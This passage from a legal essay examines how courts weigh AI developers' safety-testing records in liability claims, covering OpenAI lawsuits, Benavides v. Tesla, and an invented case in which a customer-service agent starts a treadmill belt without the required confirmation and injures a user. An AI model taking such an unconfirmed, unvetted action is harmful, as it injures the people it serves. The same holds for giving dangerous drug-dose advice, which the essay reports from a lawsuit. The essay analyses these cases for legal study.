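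Courts have been quicker to order access to conversations. A woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. She alleges that OpenAI deactivated his account and that a member of its safety team restored it the next day. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs within days (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). This was an emergency order, and the judge did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent.

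A developer may also try to end a case before anyone examines its tests. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a claim over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If the court agrees that OpenAI had no such duty, the quality of its safety records will not matter to that claim.

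Some claimants are using developers' own standards against them, much as Regina Peal used Cianbro's alcohol rule. In a claim over a fatal overdose, the family alleges that ChatGPT's detailed advice about drug doses "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). The metrics could help show that OpenAI foresaw the danger, but one bad conversation does not prove that the company failed to test ChatGPT against them.

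State governments are also suing. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies and deployment. Eight more state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). State officials may have more money and staff than a single family for obtaining testing records, and private claimants could benefit if those records become public.

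### Benavides v. Tesla and the missing crash data

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

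The car had recorded data in the moments around the crash. Tesla told the claimants' lawyers that it did not have the key files. An expert for the claimants then recovered data from the car's computer, including evidence that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla looked again and found the copy on its servers. The claimants accused the company of hiding or losing evidence. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and that the data supported its case that McGee was to blame.

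On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has said it will appeal.

Nobody can tell how much the missing data affected the jury, which also heard about the car's design and how Tesla had promoted Autopilot. The jury considered claims for defective design and failure to warn, not careless testing, so Tesla could not have won just by proving that its engineers had been careful. Even so, a developer that plans to rely on its records has to be able to find all of them, because jurors may distrust its favourable documents after learning that it overlooked an important file. The expert's recovery of the data also shows how a claimant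 may check what a company says it has, as was done with GPS data in Karpasitis's case.

### English fault principles and the malfunction proposal

When a claimant cannot find out what happened inside the company, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would let an English court draw inferences from poor record-keeping, while Ramakrishnan would let an American jury draw an inference from what the AI system did.

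The Taskforce's July 2026 statement does not bind English judges, but it may influence them, since the High Court adopted the reasoning of the group's 2019 statement on cryptoassets within weeks of its publication. On the Taskforce's approach, a signed checklist is evidence of care that the judge can test against the other evidence. If the company kept full logs and only the signed summary is missing, its absence may help the claimant very little, because the court has little uncertainty to resolve.

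Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the claimant could reach the jury without further evidence of breach if the model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, such as fraud, or if it clearly violated people's legitimate expectations of safe performance. He adapts the idea from product liability law, which already lets some claimants rely on a malfunction. He would also widen the duty of care so that people could recover for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.

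English law has an older rule of this kind. In *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865), bags of sugar fell on a customs officer at a warehouse. The court held that an accident is reasonable evidence of carelessness if the defendant controlled what caused it and such accidents do not ordinarily happen when people take proper care. Lord Justice Lawton reasoned similarly about the yoghurt in *Ward v Tesco*.

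The comparison with sugar also suggests an objection to Ramakrishnan's rule. Bags seldom fall from a well-run warehouse, but even a carefully tested language model will sometimes behave badly, especially if millions of people use it. One serious malfunction is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling bag. A better reason for the rule is that the developer, not the claimant, has the records, and having to face a jury gives the developer good reason to explain what it did.

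His proposal would leave developers with a less convenient checklist defence. At present, a developer with good records may ask the judge to end the case before trial on the ground that the claimant has no evidence of breach. Under the milder version of the proposal, the judge could not do so, and the developer would have to persuade the jury that it had been careful. Under the more aggressive version, the malfunction would raise a presumption against the developer, so a truthful checklist with logs attached would be much more useful than it is now. The developer could still win by showing that it had been careful, which is not a defence under strict liability.

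### A worked case: the treadmill agent

In this invented case, Harrow Fitness sells treadmills that connect to the internet. In January 2027 it releases a customer-service agent, built on another company's language model, that answers questions and can send commands to customers' machines. Before it starts a belt, the agent is supposed to ask the customer to step off and confirm that she has. Nadia talks to the agent for an hour about a belt that keeps sticking. The agent fails to ask her to step off and starts the belt while she is standing on it. She falls and breaks her hip.

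The log contains the whole conversation and the command. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) uses "autonomous drift" to mean an agent taking an unvetted action without confirming it with the user, and regards the log as the main evidence of where the agent departed from its task. Under California's AB 316, Harrow could not escape liability merely by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The log proves that the agent moved the belt, but not that Harrow was careless or that more care would have prevented the fall.

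This case assumes that the agent almost always asks for confirmation in short conversations, and that Harrow would have fixed the fault if it had found it. The table gives the likely results for five versions of what Harrow did before release. The shield in the fourth column is hypothetical, because SB 3444 covered only frontier developers and harm on a huge scale. The hypothetical shield has the same conditions as SB 3444 but also covers smaller companies and a single injury.

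| Before release | Breach in negligence | Causation in negligence | Shield like SB 3444 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist signed and true | Hard to prove | Hard to prove | Harrow protected | Nadia likely to win |
| Signed, with one false item | Strong evidence | Likely, if the missing test mattered | Protection lost if the protocol promised the test | Nadia likely to win |
| Signed and true, but a known risk omitted | Strong evidence | Likely | Harrow protected unless reckless | Nadia likely to win |
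| Tests done, no checklist | Hard to prove if logs survive | Hard to prove | Harrow protected if logs prove the tests | Nadia likely to win |
| No tests and no checklist | Very strong evidence | Depends on how rare the fault is | No protection | Nadia likely to win |

**The signed statement is true.** Harrow's engineer ran 300 long conversations on the final version, and the agent asked for confirmation in all of them. She signed for the test, and the computer logs match her entry. Suppose the agent fails to ask in one out of every 500 long conversations. Harrow then had about a 55% chance of seeing no failure in 300 tests, so its clean result was neither suspicious nor especially lucky. Nadia would have to show that a careful company would have run more tests, and that these would probably have found the fault.

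Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer that does all the standard tests is unlikely to be liable under current law. Nadia's best reply would be that Harrow could have designed the system to block the command with ordinary software until the customer confirmed that she had stepped off, instead of relying on a language model to do so. If this safeguard was cheap and reliable, the Hand formula favours it, and it would have prevented the fall. Harrow couldn't rebut this argument with the checklist, because the checklist covers only the tests. Nadia could make the argument in all five versions of the case, but in the first it may be her only one.

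Suppose instead that the engineer ticks "300 long conversations tested" without running any, and her manager signs the form. The logs show that the tests were never run. This is strong evidence of breach because Harrow itself considered the test worth doing, and the jury may also doubt the other ticks. It is not automatic proof, since Harrow could argue that the checklist went beyond reasonable care, but that would be difficult for a company whose agent can move heavy machines.

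The false tick did not itself injure Nadia, so she must prove that the missing test would have helped. Suppose that the agent forgets in one long conversation out of 50. If reasonable care required only 20 tests, they would have had about a 33% chance of revealing the fault, and she would lose on this argument. The chance rises to just above half with 35 tests and to 99.8% with 300. Harrow's checklist therefore helps her show both that the company should have tested long conversations and how many tests it should have run.

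If the false item had concerned something unrelated, such as a privacy check, it would damage Harrow's credibility but not help her prove causation. The parties may also disagree about whether an item is false. Fortune (2026) reports a dispute over whether OpenAI met its own safety framework before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required certain safeguards. OpenAI said the group had misread it, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A manager could have ticked "framework followed" believing it was true, even if an outsider would have called it false.

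**A known risk omitted.** This time every tick is true, but the checklist covers only short conversations. During a trial, two employees had reported that the agent started a belt without asking after a long chat. Harrow's position is worse than the ticks suggest, because the reports show that the danger was foreseeable and the checklist shows that nobody tested for it. The employer in *Kennedy v Cordia* had a similar problem with its risk assessments.

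Weil thinks a developer could avoid liability even if its engineers knew their safeguards would probably fail. But his example concerns a criminal who bypasses a model's safeguards to run a scam, while Nadia was a customer using the agent as Harrow intended. Causation is also simpler here because the employees had already found the fault, so she doesn't need to prove that a test would have found it. Harrow might argue that it would have released the agent with a warning to stay off the belt, and that she would have ignored it. It could also ask for lower damages because she was standing on a machine she knew was faulty.

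In this version, Harrow ran the same 300 tests as in the first, with the same clean result, but nobody signed a checklist. If the logs survive, Harrow's position is almost as strong as it was with the checklist. The logs may even be better evidence, since a computer made them at the time of the tests. But they may not identify who reviewed the results or decided to release the agent, so Harrow needs a witness who can.

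If Harrow routinely deleted the logs before anyone had reason to expect a claim, it would have to rely on the engineer's memory. A judge could believe her, as the High Court believed the manager in *Apres Lounge*, but she would be describing software tests from years earlier. The missing form makes it harder for Harrow to prove that it took care, even though it did not cause the fall.

**Neither.** Few jurors would think it reasonable to let an untested agent control treadmills, so breach is easy to prove, but causation may not be. If the fault appears in one in 50 long conversations, a reasonable number of tests would very probably have revealed it. If it appears in one in 500, 300 tests would have had only a 45% chance of revealing it, and Harrow could argue that it would probably have released the agent with the same fault even if it had been careful.

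An English judge might not let Harrow benefit from this, and could view Nadia's evidence benevolently, as in *Keefe*. Nadia could also make her argument about the design, which doesn't depend on how rare the fault is. Ramakrishnan's proposal would help her too, because starting a belt under a customer clearly contravenes legitimate expectations of safety. In the first version, the proposal would also get her to the jury, but Harrow could then answer with 300 clean tests.

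### The same accident under a shield

Suppose that in the first four versions Harrow published a safety protocol listing its planned tests, and a report summarising its risk assessments and results. In the first version, Harrow followed the protocol, so the shield would defeat Nadia's claim, including her argument about the design. The signed checklist would be useful evidence that Harrow had followed the protocol, but it would not by itself qualify Harrow for the shield. In the fourth version, the logs could prove that Harrow had followed the protocol.

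Harrow could lose the shield over the false item if it promised in the protocol to run tests on long conversations. If it promised only "appropriate testing", it might keep the shield unless the engineer's conduct counted as recklessness by the company. In the fifth version, Harrow has no shield because it published nothing.

The shield changes the result most when Harrow knew of the risk and left it out of the protocol. In a negligence claim without the shield, the employees' two reports would be among Nadia's best evidence. Under the shield, she would have to prove recklessness because Harrow followed the protocol, even though it never mentioned long conversations. She might succeed if a senior manager had read the reports and released the agent anyway. If the reports had sat unread in a support queue, Harrow would probably look careless rather than reckless, and Nadia would recover nothing.

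### The same accident under the EU directive

If Nadia lives in Germany, the new product liability rules will apply, and she will not have to prove that Harrow was careless. In every version, the log should make it fairly easy to prove a defect and its link to her injury. People are entitled to expect a treadmill not to start beneath them during a repair, and the court might presume a defect because the malfunction was so obvious.

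The records would matter mainly if the court ordered Harrow to disclose them. If Harrow then produced the checklist but withheld the logs, the presumption of a defect would apply. In the fifth version, Harrow would have no test results to disclose, but Nadia would have little need for them.

In the first version, Harrow could argue that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which generally excuses a manufacturer under the directive. Harrow would cite its 300 clean tests, but they show only that Harrow itself did not find the defect. With a fault in one of every 500 long conversations, 1,500 tests would have had about a 95% chance of revealing it, and computers could probably run that many in a day.

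Harrow would have a stronger defence if the agent had only given bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a claim by a reader of an Austrian newspaper, which had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The reader followed the advice and had a painful skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise excludes information as such, though it covers software. If the agent had told Nadia to start the belt herself while standing on it, Harrow could argue that bad information had injured her. She would reply that the defect was in the software that produced the information.
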